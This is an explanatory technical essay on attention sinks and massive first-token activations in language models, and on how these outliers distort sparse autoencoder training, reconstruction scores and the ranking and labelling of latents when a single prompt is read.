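At the first token the sum is always 1, so the output has length 1. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and attention spread evenly over ten tokens, the length falls to about 0.57, because averaging cancels much of what the value vectors don't share. In the first layer of Llama 3.1 8B, without a BOS token, the average length was also larger at the first token (0.87) than at the token with index 64 (0.59).

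Peng and colleagues cite a related experiment that supports this account. Siquan Li and colleagues stopped a token in the middle of a text from attending to earlier tokens, and that token became a sink. Increasing the variance of its attention output had the same effect, but merely making its vector longer did not.

The next step happens in a feed-forward block, the part of a layer that processes each token separately. In Llama 2 7B, according to Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, this block multiplies two nearly proportional readings of the same vector, which amounts to squaring. For a coordinate $k$ that becomes massive, the block writes approximately

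$$\lambda_k\,(s\cdot h)^2$$

where $h$ is the normalised input, $s$ is a direction and $\lambda_k$ is very large. Doubling the input's component along $s$ makes the result four times as large. The first token lines up with $s$ and most other tokens hardly do. All the massive coordinates use nearly the same $s$, so they appear together and in nearly fixed ratios.

In Llama 2 7B, the massive values appear in layer 2, in coordinates 1415 and 2533, and stay almost constant until layer 30. In Llama 2 13B, they appear in layer 4, in coordinates 2100 and 4743. Blocks near the end of both models then cancel them by writing values of the opposite sign.

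*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) describes massive activations as emerging abruptly within one layer, but *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) notes that Pythia 410M and Qwen2 7B develop them in more than one stage. In Gemma 2 2B, whose SAEs supplied most of the evidence on dense latents, the largest coordinate grows gradually from layer to layer. An SAE's layer therefore affects how large an outlier it has to reconstruct.

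### Why normalisation makes the vector nearly constant

Before each attention or feed-forward block, these models normalise the residual stream vector with the RMSNorm step described earlier. Dividing by the root mean square limits the massive coordinates but makes all the others tiny.

The published values for Llama 2 7B illustrate this. Its four largest activations in one hidden state were 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477, spread over two coordinates of two tokens: the first token and the first full stop or newline. The vector has 4,096 coordinates. Suppose that the two largest values belong to one token and the other two to the second, and ignore the remaining coordinates when calculating the norm:

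| | Larger coordinate | Smaller coordinate | A coordinate of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token with 2,622 and 1,547, normalised | 55.1 | 32.5 | 0.004 |
| Token with 802 and 477, normalised | 55.0 | 32.7 | 0.014 |

The first vector is more than three times as long as the second, but after normalisation they are almost the same, so the next block receives nearly the same input for both tokens. Pairing the values the other way gives equally close agreement.

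Each head then computes a key vector from this input, and the score depends on how well the key matches the later token's query vector:

$$\ell_{ij} = \frac{\lVert q_i\rVert\,\lVert k_j\rVert\cos(q_i,k_j)}{\sqrt{d}}$$

where $d$ is the head's dimension. Since the input is nearly constant, the first token's key is too, and training can align a head's queries with it for almost any text. Gu and colleagues found that in LLaMA3-8B the first token's key is shorter than the other keys, but its cosine with the queries is much higher. So the high score comes from the direction of the key, and the huge norm of the residual stream vector contributes only by fixing that direction.

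### What happens when researchers change the large coordinates

Larry Dial tested the final step in GPT-2 small, where coordinate 447 reaches about 3,000 at the first position. Dial raised this coordinate slightly after normalisation and recomputed the attention. In layers 4 to 11, attention to the first token increased for 99.9% of combinations of head and later position. Lowering it had the opposite effect. The main test used only one short prompt. Because the changes were small, they show that the coordinate affects attention but not that the sink would disappear without it.

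Stronger interventions on LLaMA3-8B do remove the sink. When *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* deleted what the first layer's feed-forward block writes at the BOS token, no sink formed at any depth. Li removed it by holding three massive coordinates at fixed values. But Li also reports that GPT-2 and Pythia implement the sink elsewhere, so the LLaMA3-8B result may not apply to them. Dial's result is compatible with these findings if coordinate 447 is only one of several things that direct attention to the first token in GPT-2.

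Sun, Chen and colleagues set the massive activations in LLaMA2-7B, at most four numbers, to zero in the layer where they first appear. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, became infinite, and average accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning tests dropped from 69% to 37%. Setting the same number of median-sized activations to zero did no harm, and accuracy stayed at 69% when the massive activations were replaced with their averages over 100 texts. The model therefore depends heavily on these activations, but they carry almost no information about the particular text.

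### When sinks appear in training

To study the causes, Gu and colleagues trained small Llama-style models with about 60 million parameters, not counting the embeddings. They counted a head as having a sink if the first token received more than 30% of the head's attention on average. The sink rate is the share of heads that have a sink.

Sinks appeared after 1,000 to 2,000 training steps, or roughly one to two billion tokens. They appeared later with a lower learning rate and not at all with sufficiently restricted training data. Even a model with no explicit position encoding developed them.

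The team then gave each head an additional learnable key that belonged to no token and had a value vector fixed at zero. About 73% of heads now had their sink on this key, and none had it on the first token. The massive activations also disappeared, and the model predicted text as well as before. Gu and colleagues therefore describe the first token as a key bias, because it supplies a constant key for heads to match and the content of its value hardly matters. When they replaced the zero value with a large fixed vector, the sink moved back to the first token, presumably because attending to the additional key now changed the output too much.

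Another experiment removed the requirement that attention weights add up to one. With a sigmoid function, which calculates each weight separately, the sink rate was close to zero and the massive activations disappeared. Making the sigmoid weights add up to one again raised the sink rate to 30%. In a model with a billion parameters, separate sigmoid weights reduced the sink rate from 45% to about 2%, but slightly increased the prediction loss, from 3.07 to 3.10. So the sum constraint is at least part of the cause.

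### The BOS token, the first position and full stops

People often speak of "the BOS sink", but in an ordinary prompt the BOS token is also in the first position. Peng and colleagues separated the two by removing the BOS token, so that an ordinary token came first. Barbero and colleagues had done this in 2025 and reported a weaker sink, but they averaged over all layers. Peng and colleagues also calculated the sink rate without the first two layers:

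| Model | All layers, with BOS | All layers, without BOS | After two layers, with BOS | After two layers, without BOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 93.7% | 89.4% | 95.4% | 95.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 90.3% | 79.5% | 91.5% | 90.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 96.1% | 89.8% | 96.7% | 96.7% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 87.5% | 1.9% | 87.9% | 1.9% |

In the Llama models, the BOS token matters only for the first two layers. After that, whichever token comes first becomes the sink. In Mistral, the sink depends almost entirely on the BOS token. *House of Cards* (2024) found something similar for massive activations in Mistral-7B. Without a BOS token, they appeared at the first full stop rather than the first token. Adding a BOS token at the start moved them from the full stop to the BOS token.

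Peng and colleagues think Mistral never learned a positional sink because its training used a sliding window, in which later tokens can no longer attend to the first one. This explanation is doubtful, because small models that Gu and colleagues trained with sliding windows did develop a sink on the first token of the whole text.

In most models, being first is enough to give a token massive activations. Sun, Canziani and colleagues put each token in the vocabulary first in seven Llama and Qwen models. At least 98% of the tokens developed massive activations there, but they rarely did so in later positions. The tokens that didn't develop them in first position were mostly rare characters whose vectors had barely changed during training.

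However, a token can develop massive activations without being first. When Gu and colleagues filled a text with copies of a single token, all the copies developed massive activations in the Llama and Mistral models, and the sink disappeared because the copies shared the attention. Under rotary encoding, the copies have identical value vectors. Any weighted average of these is the same vector, so each copy gets the same attention output as a token that attends only to itself. GPT-2 XL adds a different position vector at each place, which keeps the copies distinct, and its sink rate only fell from 77% to 62%.

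Some later tokens also develop massive activations. Sun, Chen and colleagues divided models into three groups:

| Tokens with massive activations | Examples |
|---|---|
| First token only | LLaMA2-13B, MPT, GPT-2 |
| First token and the first full stop or newline | LLaMA2-7B, LLaMA2-7B-Chat |
| First token, punctuation, newlines and some words such as "and" or "of" | LLaMA2-70B, Mixtral-8x7B, Phi-2 |

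According to Sun, Canziani and colleagues, punctuation marks and newlines attend mainly to themselves in the early layers, whatever comes before them, so their attention output is close to the first token's. The feed-forward block then amplifies it in the same way. In the ferry sentence, the full stop after "storm" is the first in the text, so it would probably have massive activations in LLaMA2-7B too, even though it is the last token.

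### What is the sink for?

Researchers broadly agree that heads use the sink when they have little to copy, but disagree about what the model gains from it. Sun, Chen and colleagues think the model stores important constants at these tokens and adds them to the attention output. Gu and colleagues' experiment with a zero-valued key counts against this, because that sink added nothing to the output and worked just as well. The collapse of LLaMA2-7B doesn't settle the matter, because removing the massive activations probably also removed the sink, so heads would have had to copy from tokens they would normally ignore.

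Another account is that the sink slows the mixing of information between tokens. Every attention layer adds an average of other tokens' information to each token, so after dozens of layers the tokens could become hard to tell apart. Heads that attend mostly to a token with a tiny value vector slow this down. Li's measurements are consistent with this account. For each head, Li calculated a lower bound on how much differences between tokens could be amplified by applying the head's attention pattern repeatedly, then compared it with the bound for patterns with shuffled weights. In Llama-3-8B, the bound was smaller than for the shuffled patterns in 99.7% of heads. Holding the three massive coordinates fixed raised the bound from 1.4 to 7.4. But the bound depends only on the attention weights, so these results don't show that slower mixing improves the model's predictions.

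Sun, Canziani and colleagues argue instead that sinks let the model adjust the output of each head and bias some heads towards nearby tokens. These accounts can all be partly right, since a head that is mostly switched off also mixes less information between tokens.

There is more disagreement about whether a stronger sink makes a better model. Peng and colleagues say that higher sink rates consistently go with better performance in comparable settings, but their results include exceptions. Of their three baseline models, which differ in learning rate, the one with the lowest sink rate (33%) had the best average test score. One of their new training methods also improved the average score at two learning rates while lowering the sink rate.

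### Separating massive activations from sinks

Massive activations produce the sink in LLaMA3-8B, but a model can learn to have one without the other. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens and changed only the normalisation:

| Normalisation | Sink rate | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before each block, as usual | 46.0% | 3,818 | 10.1 |
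| Before and after each block | 44.7% | 520 | 9.8 |
| After each block, and before it only for queries and keys | 42.0% | 92 | 10.0 |
| DynamicTanh, which limits each coordinate separately | 61.0% | 153 | 10.0 |

The last model had the second-smallest activations but the highest sink rate. It still used the first token as its sink, through some other mechanism. Large activations don't guarantee a higher sink rate either. Without weight decay, a penalty on large weights, the biggest activation rose above 12,000 while the sink rate fell to 34%.

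Normalising after each block may not prevent massive activations in every model. Gemma 2 2B does this, and its largest coordinate still reaches about 3,000, perhaps because a learned scale after the normalisation enlarges that coordinate again in each layer.

Gated attention lets the model reduce a head's output directly, by a factor calculated from the current token's vector. In experiments by Sun, Canziani and colleagues, this nearly eliminated both sinks and massive activations with little effect on perplexity. Gates that depended only on the token's position or initial embedding left strong sinks in place. This fits the idea that heads use the sink when the current context contains nothing for them to copy, since a gate would then have to respond to the context to replace the sink.

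Peng and colleagues compared gated attention with a method that keeps the sink. The latter reserves some coordinates of the residual stream for the first token and sets them to zero everywhere else, so the model doesn't need huge values to mark that token. In models with about 1.4 billion parameters, trained at one learning rate, the sink rate was 0.5% with gated attention and 71% with reserved coordinates. Their average test scores were almost the same, 54.55% and 54.60%, and both were higher than the ordinary model's 52.26%. With either design, an SAE would not have to reconstruct such extreme values at the first token.

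## What do sparse autoencoders do with the first token?

Models without such changes still have extreme values at the first token, so anyone who trains an SAE on them has to decide whether to keep the first token in the training data, rescale it or leave it out. This decision affects which latents the SAE learns and whether its output on the first token means anything.

### Nearly half the error in one token

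The reconstruction error is a squared distance, so a token matters to training in proportion to the square of its norm, which is the length of its vector. If the first of $N$ tokens has norm $r$ and all the others have norm 1, its share of the total squared norm is

$$\frac{r^2}{r^2 + N - 1}$$

With $r = 30$ and 1,024 tokens, the first token's share is 900 out of 1,923, or about 47%. At the start of training, when the SAE reconstructs nothing well, it therefore contributes almost as much to the error as the other 1,023 tokens together. A 1% error in its vector adds as much to the total error as a 30% error in an ordinary token's vector. The share is even larger in short sequences. With 64 tokens, it is 61% even if $r$ is only 10.

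The SAE can remove most of this error with a single latent. A BOS token at the start of a text can attend only to itself, so its vector at any given layer is the same in every text, and a latent that fires only there can reconstruct it. This latent adds only about 0.001 to L0 but removes nearly half of the total squared norm from the error, more than any latent about the content of the text could. If the training texts start with ordinary words instead, their first vectors differ a little, but the massive coordinates are nearly the same, so one latent still covers most of the norm.

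The first token can also inflate an SAE's reconstruction score. Suppose a sequence has 1,024 tokens, and the first has 900 times the squared norm of each of the others. If an SAE reconstructs practically all of the first token's squared norm and 70% of the others', its score over the whole sequence is $(900 + 0.7 \times 1{,}023)/1{,}923$, or 84%. Reconstruction scores are therefore comparable only if the first token is handled the same way in each.

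### The first-token latent in GPT-2 small

Gao and colleagues kept the first position in the training data for their GPT-2 small SAEs. The third-densest latent was always a first-token latent. Its large value always appeared at the first token and was usually between 14.6 and 14.8. One would expect such a narrow range if the first token's vector is almost the same in every text.

However, the latent was active on about 30% of all tokens. Only one token in 64 (1.6%) in this data is in the first position, so about 95% of the latent's activations must have been on later tokens. These activations were much weaker and looked unrelated to one another. Gao and colleagues conjecture that they are interference, meaning that the vectors of later tokens happen to have a small component along the first-token direction.

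A TopK SAE is prone to this because it has no minimum activation. A JumpReLU SAE could learn a threshold that removes the weak values if they contribute little to the reconstruction. But the weak values may not be noise, because ordinary tokens might vary along the same direction for reasons unrelated to the start of the text. The opposite latent that always accompanied this one is consistent with that.

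The latent's density and importance therefore measure different things. Gao and colleagues define importance as the mean squared activation, which approximates how much a latent reduces the error. A value of 14.7 on one token in 64 contributes about 3.4 to this mean. If all the weak activations had a value of 1 (an invented figure), they would add only 0.28, so 5% of the firings would account for over 90% of the importance. If this latent fired weakly on "ferry", that would not show that the model treats "ferry" as the start of something.

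Good reconstruction of the first token can also be misleading. Gao and colleagues found that the first position was exceptionally easy to reconstruct relative to its norm. But in the layers where that norm was very large, replacing the activations with the SAE's reconstructions harmed predictions more at the first position than elsewhere.

For example, suppose a text starts with an ordinary word whose vector has norm 30, but only a component of norm 1 encodes which word it is. An SAE that loses only this component has a relative squared error of $1/900$, or about 0.1%. But the reconstruction no longer encodes which word it was, so the model predicts the next one badly. Gao and colleagues similarly suggest that the large directions matter for predictions at later tokens and not at the first token itself. The latents listed for a first word may therefore fail to identify it, even when the reconstruction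 looks almost perfect by squared error.

### One scale for all tokens or one for each

Papers often mention that they "normalise" activations before training, but the term covers two procedures with very different effects on outliers.

Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, divided every vector by the same constant, chosen to make the mean squared norm equal to 1. This let them use similar training settings for all layers, even though norms can differ by orders of magnitude between layers. They then adjusted the SAE's weights to absorb the constant, so users can feed in the model's activations unchanged. McDougall and colleagues did the same for Gemma Scope 2. Because the constant is the same for every token, a vector 30 times as long as the others stays 30 times as long.

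Gao and colleagues instead subtracted the mean of each token's vector from its coordinates, then scaled all the vectors to the same norm. The model's next block normalises its input in much the same way, so the SAE and the block work with roughly the same vectors. The researchers believe one of the main effects of this scaling is to reduce the weight of first positions in training.

The table applies each procedure to the sequence of 1,024 tokens:

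| Treatment | Norm of first token | Norm of other tokens | First token's share of squared norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 1 | 47% |
| One constant, calculated with the first token | 21.9 | 0.73 | 47% |
| Each token scaled to norm 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.1% |
| First token left out | – | 1 | 0% |

In the second row, dividing by a constant inflated by the outlier also cuts the squared error on ordinary tokens by a factor of almost 1.9, but leaves an L0 penalty unchanged. The SAE will therefore have fewer active latents on those tokens than it otherwise would at the same $\lambda$. Leaving the first token out before calculating the constant avoids this.

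Even after every token is scaled to the same norm, the first token still points in nearly the same direction in every text, so a latent for it is still useful, and the GPT-2 SAEs learned one. This kind of scaling is also more work for the user, because the factor differs for each token and cannot be folded into fixed SAE weights. Anyone who inspects a prompt has to apply it again. Two tokens with the same latent activation can also have very different amounts of the latent's direction in the original residual stream.

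### What an SAE does with a vector it has never seen

Lieberum and colleagues excluded BOS, end-of-sequence and padding tokens from the activations used to train the Gemma Scope SAEs. The language model still processed the BOS token, and later tokens could attend to it. Because the BOS activation, an outlier, was left out of training, the SAEs don't need to use latents to reconstruct it, but their output on the BOS token is extrapolated from other tokens.

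A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how badly this can go. Suppose activations have 2,500 coordinates, and the norm is 1 for ordinary tokens and 30 for the BOS token. The SAE has 16,384 latents, each with a threshold of 0.1, no constant term and an encoder direction of length 1 that is random relative to the BOS vector. At the BOS token, the typical size of a latent's input is

$$\frac{30}{\sqrt{2{,}500}} = 0.6$$

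On the BOS token, the typical accidental overlap is six times the threshold, so about 43% of the latents (roughly 7,100) fire. On an ordinary token, the typical overlap is 0.02 and almost never reaches the threshold. If each decoder direction equals its encoder direction, the reconstruction of the BOS token would be nearly four times as long as the real vector, and its error would be larger than if the SAE had returned zero.

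Real encoder directions are not random, so an actual SAE may behave better, or fail in the opposite way. If the large coordinates push most latents' inputs below their thresholds, almost nothing fires and the SAE returns little more than its constant vector, so the error is nearly the whole BOS vector. With a TopK SAE, you couldn't detect the failure even from the number of latents listed, because the SAE would choose $k$ latents as usual.

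Neuronpedia has a likely example of such output being mistaken for a feature. Its automatic explanation for latent 3358 in a Gemma Scope SAE for layer 1 of Gemma 2 9B is that the latent responds to the BOS token. The SAE's training data excluded that token, so the SAE cannot have learned a latent for it. The latent may well do something else on ordinary tokens, which the explanation misses because the explainer was given high values at BOS.

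The three collections whose papers describe their conventions in most detail compare as follows:

| SAEs | First token in training | Scaling |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-2 small | Kept | Each token to the same norm |
| Gemma Scope | BOS left out | One constant |
| Gemma Scope 2 | BOS probably left out | One constant |

The entry for Gemma Scope 2 is an inference. McDougall and colleagues largely kept the earlier training method and discuss only what they changed, and they don't mention a change here. They state that they masked padding, start and end tokens when calculating reconstruction scores, so the published scores don't measure how these SAEs behave on the BOS token.

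Leaving out BOS also doesn't remove every outlier. In LLaMA2-7B, the first full stop or newline has massive activations too. Its norm is about a third of the first token's, if the published values belong together as assumed earlier. If the first token has norm 30, a full stop with norm 10 would still account for about 9% of the squared norm in the rest of a 1,024-token sequence. An SAE for such a model could learn a latent for the outlier direction even if it was never trained on a BOS token.

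### Prompts without a BOS token

An SAE's conventions matter most when the inspected prompt differs from the training data. The simplest mismatch is a missing BOS token. If someone runs the ferry sentence through a Llama model without one, "The" comes first and becomes the attention sink. Its vector is then an outlier, and an SAE trained without first positions had no such vectors in its training data.

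A strange list of latents is worse on an ordinary word than on the BOS token, because a switch that hides BOS doesn't hide the list, and a reader may try to explain the latents by the meaning of "The". In Mistral 7B, the outlier would more likely be on the first full stop, so the strange list might appear there, after "storm".

Inspecting a single word without a BOS token is the extreme case, because the first position is the only one. Putting almost any token before the word gives a vector much closer to the word's vector in running text, although the BOS token works best for Gemma models.

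A text can also end up with two BOS tokens, because some chat templates already contain one and the tokenizer may add another. In a model with rotary encoding, both copies then have massive activations, and both need hiding.

### Packed training sequences

Many SAEs are trained on packed sequences, made by joining documents end to end and cutting the result into blocks of fixed length, often 2,048 or 4,096 tokens. *Breaking the Block* (Li, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports that large collections such as Gemma Scope and Llama Scope (a set of SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B) tend to inherit this practice from language model training.

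Packing makes early positions rare. The first 25 positions make up 1.2% of a 2,048-token block, compared with 39% of the 64-token contexts of Gao and colleagues. But a short prompt consists entirely of early positions. The nine tokens of the ferry sentence, for example, are at positions that supply less than 0.5% of the data in 2,048-token blocks. An SAE trained on long blocks therefore has little training data like the short prompts that people often type, even though the first token's share of attention changes fastest at these early positions.

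In a packed block, tokens can also attend to earlier, unrelated documents. Li and colleagues argue that this is particularly harmful for models trained to follow instructions. They treat its effect on the SAE's training updates as zero-mean random noise and show that it lowers the signal-to-noise ratio. This follows almost directly from the assumption, so their measurements are more informative. They measured a ratio of 0.26 with packing and 0.50 when they ran each chat through the model separately.

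### Chat templates

A chat template surrounds each message with special tokens that mark who is speaking and where a turn begins or ends. Li and colleagues measured how well SAEs reconstruct these tokens. They trained three SAEs, one each on separate chats, packed chats and packed text of the kind used to train base models. On layer 18 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the error score on special tokens was 0.65 for the SAE trained on separate chats, 1.51 for the one trained on packed chats and 5.20 for the one trained on packed text. The scores are on a logarithmic scale, so the largest error is not eight times the smallest.

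Some of this difference may come from a single outlier, the turn-opening marker at the start of every Qwen2.5 chat. No separate BOS token comes before it. Like a BOS token, it has the same vector in every chat, so an SAE trained on separate chats only has to memorise that vector. The packed SAEs were trained on 40.96 million tokens in blocks of 2,048, which gives 20,000 first positions, and many of these would have held whatever word followed the cut. If the special-token score includes the opening marker, its huge norm could dominate the average. Scoring the opening marker separately from the later ones would show whether the SAE had also improved on the rest of the template.

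An outlier probably doesn't explain all the benefits. In Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, Li and colleagues rated 21.1% of the latents from separate chats as high quality, compared with 7.0% and 10.2% for the packed SAEs. But Lieberum and colleagues trained even their smallest SAEs on 4 billion tokens, about a hundred times as many as Li and colleagues used, so the gap might narrow with longer training.

All these SAEs came from the team's modified version of SAELens, an open-source training library. A user therefore can't tell from the library's name alone how an SAE's training handled document boundaries.

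Discarding every special token along with BOS would be a mistake. Unlike a BOS token at the start, a marker later in the chat can attend to all the messages before it, so it may carry information about them. Li and colleagues found that changing the activations of special tokens through an SAE can improve the text the model generates. These tokens are worth reading if the SAE has seen them in training. An SAE trained only on ordinary documents may be extrapolating on the markers, even if their norms are typical. To make their chat SAEs, McDougall and colleagues continued training the base-model SAEs on user prompts and Gemma's responses to them.

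Before interpreting a prompt, it helps to list each token's activation norm, number of active latents and relative reconstruction error. An unusually high number of active latents or a large error can be a sign that the SAE is extrapolating beyond its training data. The norm is also needed because an SAE trained with first tokens included may reconstruct the first token almost perfectly, even when none of the active latents represent the word.

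## How do these latents mislead someone reading a single prompt?

Even when the SAE suits the prompt, each token's list of active latents is long, and dense latents make up much of it. A reader must rank or summarise the list, and several common methods favour latents that carry little information about the text.

### How crowded is a reading?

Sun and colleagues found 21 dense letter latents at layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, which made up 20% of all dense latents there, so the SAE has about 105 dense latents among its 16,384. The same calculation for the class that includes the entropy latents gives about 120, and rounding in the published percentages could account for most of the difference.

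Each of the 105 dense latents has a density above 0.1, so together they add more than ten entries to the average token's list. The true number is probably higher, because the seven dense letter latents whose densities the paper gives average 0.14, and many other dense latents exceed 0.3. If the average across all 105 were 0.2, each token would have 21 dense entries on average.

Two SAEs with the same number of latents suggest how long the whole list is. Neuronpedia gives an L0, the average number of latents active per token, of 84 for one at layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B and 114 for one at layer 31 of Gemma 2 9B. If the list at layer 25 has 84 entries, at least one in eight is dense, or one in four if the average density is 0.2. With 114 entries, those shares fall to 9% and 18%. Lists at the middle layers probably contain fewer dense latents, because the number of dense latents rises in the last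 two layers.

*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) lists six latents in Llama Scope that fire on more than 90% of tokens. Two of them are in layer 15 and fire on 93.5% and 96.7% of tokens, so they fire together on at least 90%. The automatic label of the denser one is "references to discussions or mentions of climate change and its impacts". Seeing it fire can raise the probability that a text is about climate change by a factor of at most 1.03, by the $1/p$ ceiling.

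### Ranking the latents

The invented ferry sentence shows how such latents affect a ranking. The table summarises the five latents over the sentence's nine tokens. The last row, which is new and also invented, gives each latent's average activation in a large corpus, counting only the tokens where it fires.

| | Latent A | Latent B | Latent C | Latent D | Latent E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responds to | Unknown | Place in the sentence | BOS token | Boats and sea travel | Bad weather |
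| Highest activation | 4.8 | 4.9 | 412.0 | 9.2 | 8.6 |
| Sum over the tokens | 31.2 | 19.8 | 412.0 | 13.8 | 11.6 |
| Tokens on which it fires | 8 | 7 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Average share of a token's total activation | 43% | 23% | 11% | 14% | 9% |
| Density | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.001 | 0.0006 | 0.0009 |
| Typical activation | 4.0 | 7.0 | 412.0 | 4.0 | 4.3 |

Someone who looks at the strongest latent on each token will mostly see dense ones. On six of the eight tokens after BOS, the strongest latent is A or B. D is strongest only on "ferry", and E only on "storm". On "left" and "Bergen", D is active but A is stronger.

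To summarise a whole prompt, researchers usually pool each latent's values, combining them across all tokens into one number. Taking the maximum ranks C first when the BOS token is included. Excluding that token puts D and E ahead of B and A, which is the order a reader would want. Taking the sum ranks A and B first even without the BOS token, because they fire on so many tokens.

Averaging over the tokens doesn't remove the BOS problem either. In the ferry sentence, C's average is 45.8, about 13 times A's. If A kept firing at about 3.9 on every later token, its average would overtake C's only once the text reached about 107 tokens.

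Ronge and colleagues found real latents that behave partly like C. In layer 20 of Llama 3.1 8B, a latent labeled "monetary values and financial information" reaches 156.0 on the BOS token, and another, labeled "phrases related to weight loss and body shaping techniques", reaches 100.5. These values recur in every prompt that starts with a BOS token. Ranking latents by their maximum activation would probably put both near the top for the ferry sentence. Their labels may still be right for ordinary words, since steering with the latents often produced text that matched the labels.

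There are good reasons to use the maximum once the first token is excluded. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026), which pools a model's activation vectors directly, notes that the maximum is more sensitive to outliers than the average but strengthens signals that are active on only a few tokens. The maximum worked best on two of the paper's three classification tasks, and the last token's vector worked best on the third. Smith and colleagues also generally got their best results with the maximum when they tested whether a model's activations reveal harmful requests. Reading only the marker that ends the user's turn worked about as well, and using a fixed token like this also excludes the BOS token.

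Comparing prompts of different lengths causes another problem. *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) compares latents on a prompt with and without an added reminder, and averages over tokens to allow for the difference in length. If a prompt doubles in length, the sum for a latent like A roughly doubles and its average stays the same. For a latent like C, the sum stays the same and the average halves. Length alone can therefore produce an apparent change in one kind of latent under each method. The paper's conclusions were consistent across sums and averages, which makes it less likely that they were due to length alone.

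Leaving out the BOS token before averaging avoids both false changes. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) pools only over the text's own tokens. It also leaves the BOS position unchanged when it switches latents off to measure their effect, because a change there would mainly measure damage to the attention sink.

*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) ranks latents by their average percentage contribution across all tokens. If contribution means a latent's share of a token's total activation, averaging limits C's score to one ninth in the ferry sentence, because C has all of the activation on the BOS token and none on the others. A and B still rank first. The paper uses the ranking to choose a range of latents to evaluate, so including the dominant ones is useful there.

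### Labels and weak activations

Suppose latent D is labelled "boats and travel by sea" and fires on "Bergen" with a value of only 1.9. A reader may conclude that the model represents Bergen as a port, but the label is probably based mostly on texts in which D fired much more strongly. The weak value might be left over from "ferry", or it might be interference, like most firings of the first-token latent in GPT-2 small.

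One remedy is to ignore activations that are small for that latent. *BehaviorBox* (2025), which uses SAEs to find kinds of words that one language model predicts better than another, does this before it labels a latent. It keeps a word if the activation is in the top 75% or exceeds a quarter of the latent's highest value. If D's highest value in a large corpus were 12, applying only the second condition would remove both "left" and "Bergen". However, the activation on "left" may be correct, because the model may well keep track that it was a boat that left.

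If a cut-off is set as a fraction of a latent's maximum activation, that maximum has to come from an ordinary token. The "monetary values" latent in layer 20 reaches its maximum on the BOS token, so a cut-off at a quarter of the maximum would be 39, which could remove every mention of money.

Even strong activations don't always match a latent's label. Ronge and colleagues describe a latent in layer 29, labelled "references to coffee", that also fires on "coffin", apparently because it responds to the letters "coff". Another, labelled as exposure to hazards or influential experiences, fires on "exposure" in a sentence about photography.

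They also tested how reliable the details of a label are. Layer 18 has five latents with labels about coffee, such as "references to cafés and coffee culture". For each latent, the team chose ten terms that fitted its label particularly well and measured all five latents on them. After the team put the latents on a common scale, the latent with the matching label responded most strongly in only two of the five groups. The team chose these examples to probe for weaknesses, so they don't show how often labels are wrong.

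### Position mistaken for meaning

Latent B activates at 4.2 on "storm" and 4.9 on the full stop. Someone who saw only this sentence couldn't tell whether B responds to the storm, to the end of the sentence or to the number of words so far.

Using several similar short sentences doesn't necessarily help, because the same kind of word may always appear in the same position. Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026) had this problem with an SAE for layer 30 of LLaMA-3-8B in *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*. They selected groups of latents for nouns, verbs and other word classes from an annotated corpus, then tested the groups on simple sentences such as "I see the dog" and "I walk". On average, the groups detected 94% of the words they should have, but only 19% of their detections were correct.

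Some of the false detections came from latents that respond to whatever word comes first. Most of the sentences Bondielli and colleagues used start with "I", so a first-word latent looks just like a pronoun latent. When they put a prefix from a different word class in front of each sentence, the activations moved to the prefix. They don't report how many of the false detections came from these latents.

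This directly demonstrates one error, but nobody seems to have measured how often people misread lists of latents in these ways. The ferry sentence only illustrates how the errors arise.

### Three corrections and what they discard

A reader can try to correct the ranking using information about how each latent normally behaves. The next table shows three such corrections to the highest activations in the ferry sentence.

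| Correction | Resulting order |
|---|---|
| None | C (412), D (9.2), E (8.6), B (4.9), A (4.8) |
| Divide by typical activation | D (2.3), E (2.0), A (1.2), C (1.0), B (0.7) |
| Multiply by $-\log_2$ of density | C (4,106), D (98), E (87), B (7.4), A (6.0) |
| Hide latents with density above 0.1 | C (412), D (9.2), E (8.6) |

Dividing by the typical activation gives the best result here. It even deals with C, because a latent that always fires with the same strength scores 1. But a latent for Arabic script that fired equally strongly on every Arabic token would also score 1. It would rank below A in this table, although its firing is much stronger evidence about the text. A latent's score shows whether it is firing unusually strongly compared with its typical activation, which can differ from how informative it is.

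Dividing by a latent's typical activation can also magnify noise. If the typical activation is 0.05, a chance value of 0.2 scores 4, well above D's. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports a related problem with statistics divided by their spread. Most of the spread came from reconstruction noise and inflated the result, so the paper used the raw difference.

The logarithm of the density is easier to interpret, because $-\log_2 p$ is the $1/p$ ceiling in bits, or the most evidence that a firing can provide. It is 1.3 bits for A and 10.7 for D. Multiplying the activation by this number puts A and B well below D and E. C stays first because it is both rare and very strong, so the reader still has to hide the BOS token.

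This weighting makes the problem of weak activations worse. On "Bergen", D has the lowest raw value of the three active latents, but its weighted score is 20, compared with 4.0 for A and 3.2 for B. If D's activation is only interference, the weighting has ranked a false reading first. Latents that fire on one token in ten million, which Bricken and colleagues found almost impossible to interpret, would get the largest weights, at about 23 bits. A context-binding latent with a density of 0.2 gets only 2.3 bits, although a switch between the two halves of its pair may mark a change of subject.

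A density limit removes such a latent completely. *ContextBench* (2025) chooses latents for a benchmark by discarding those with a density above 2% or below 0.001%. This avoids latents that are almost always or almost never on, but it would also exclude every dense latent that Sun and colleagues explained.

The right density limit depends on the size of the dictionary, since average density is L0 divided by the number of latents. *ContextBench* calls a Gemma Scope latent high-density above 0.5%, but lowers the threshold to 0.061% for a much larger Llama Scope SAE. A fixed limit of 0.1 is therefore more lenient in a large dictionary.

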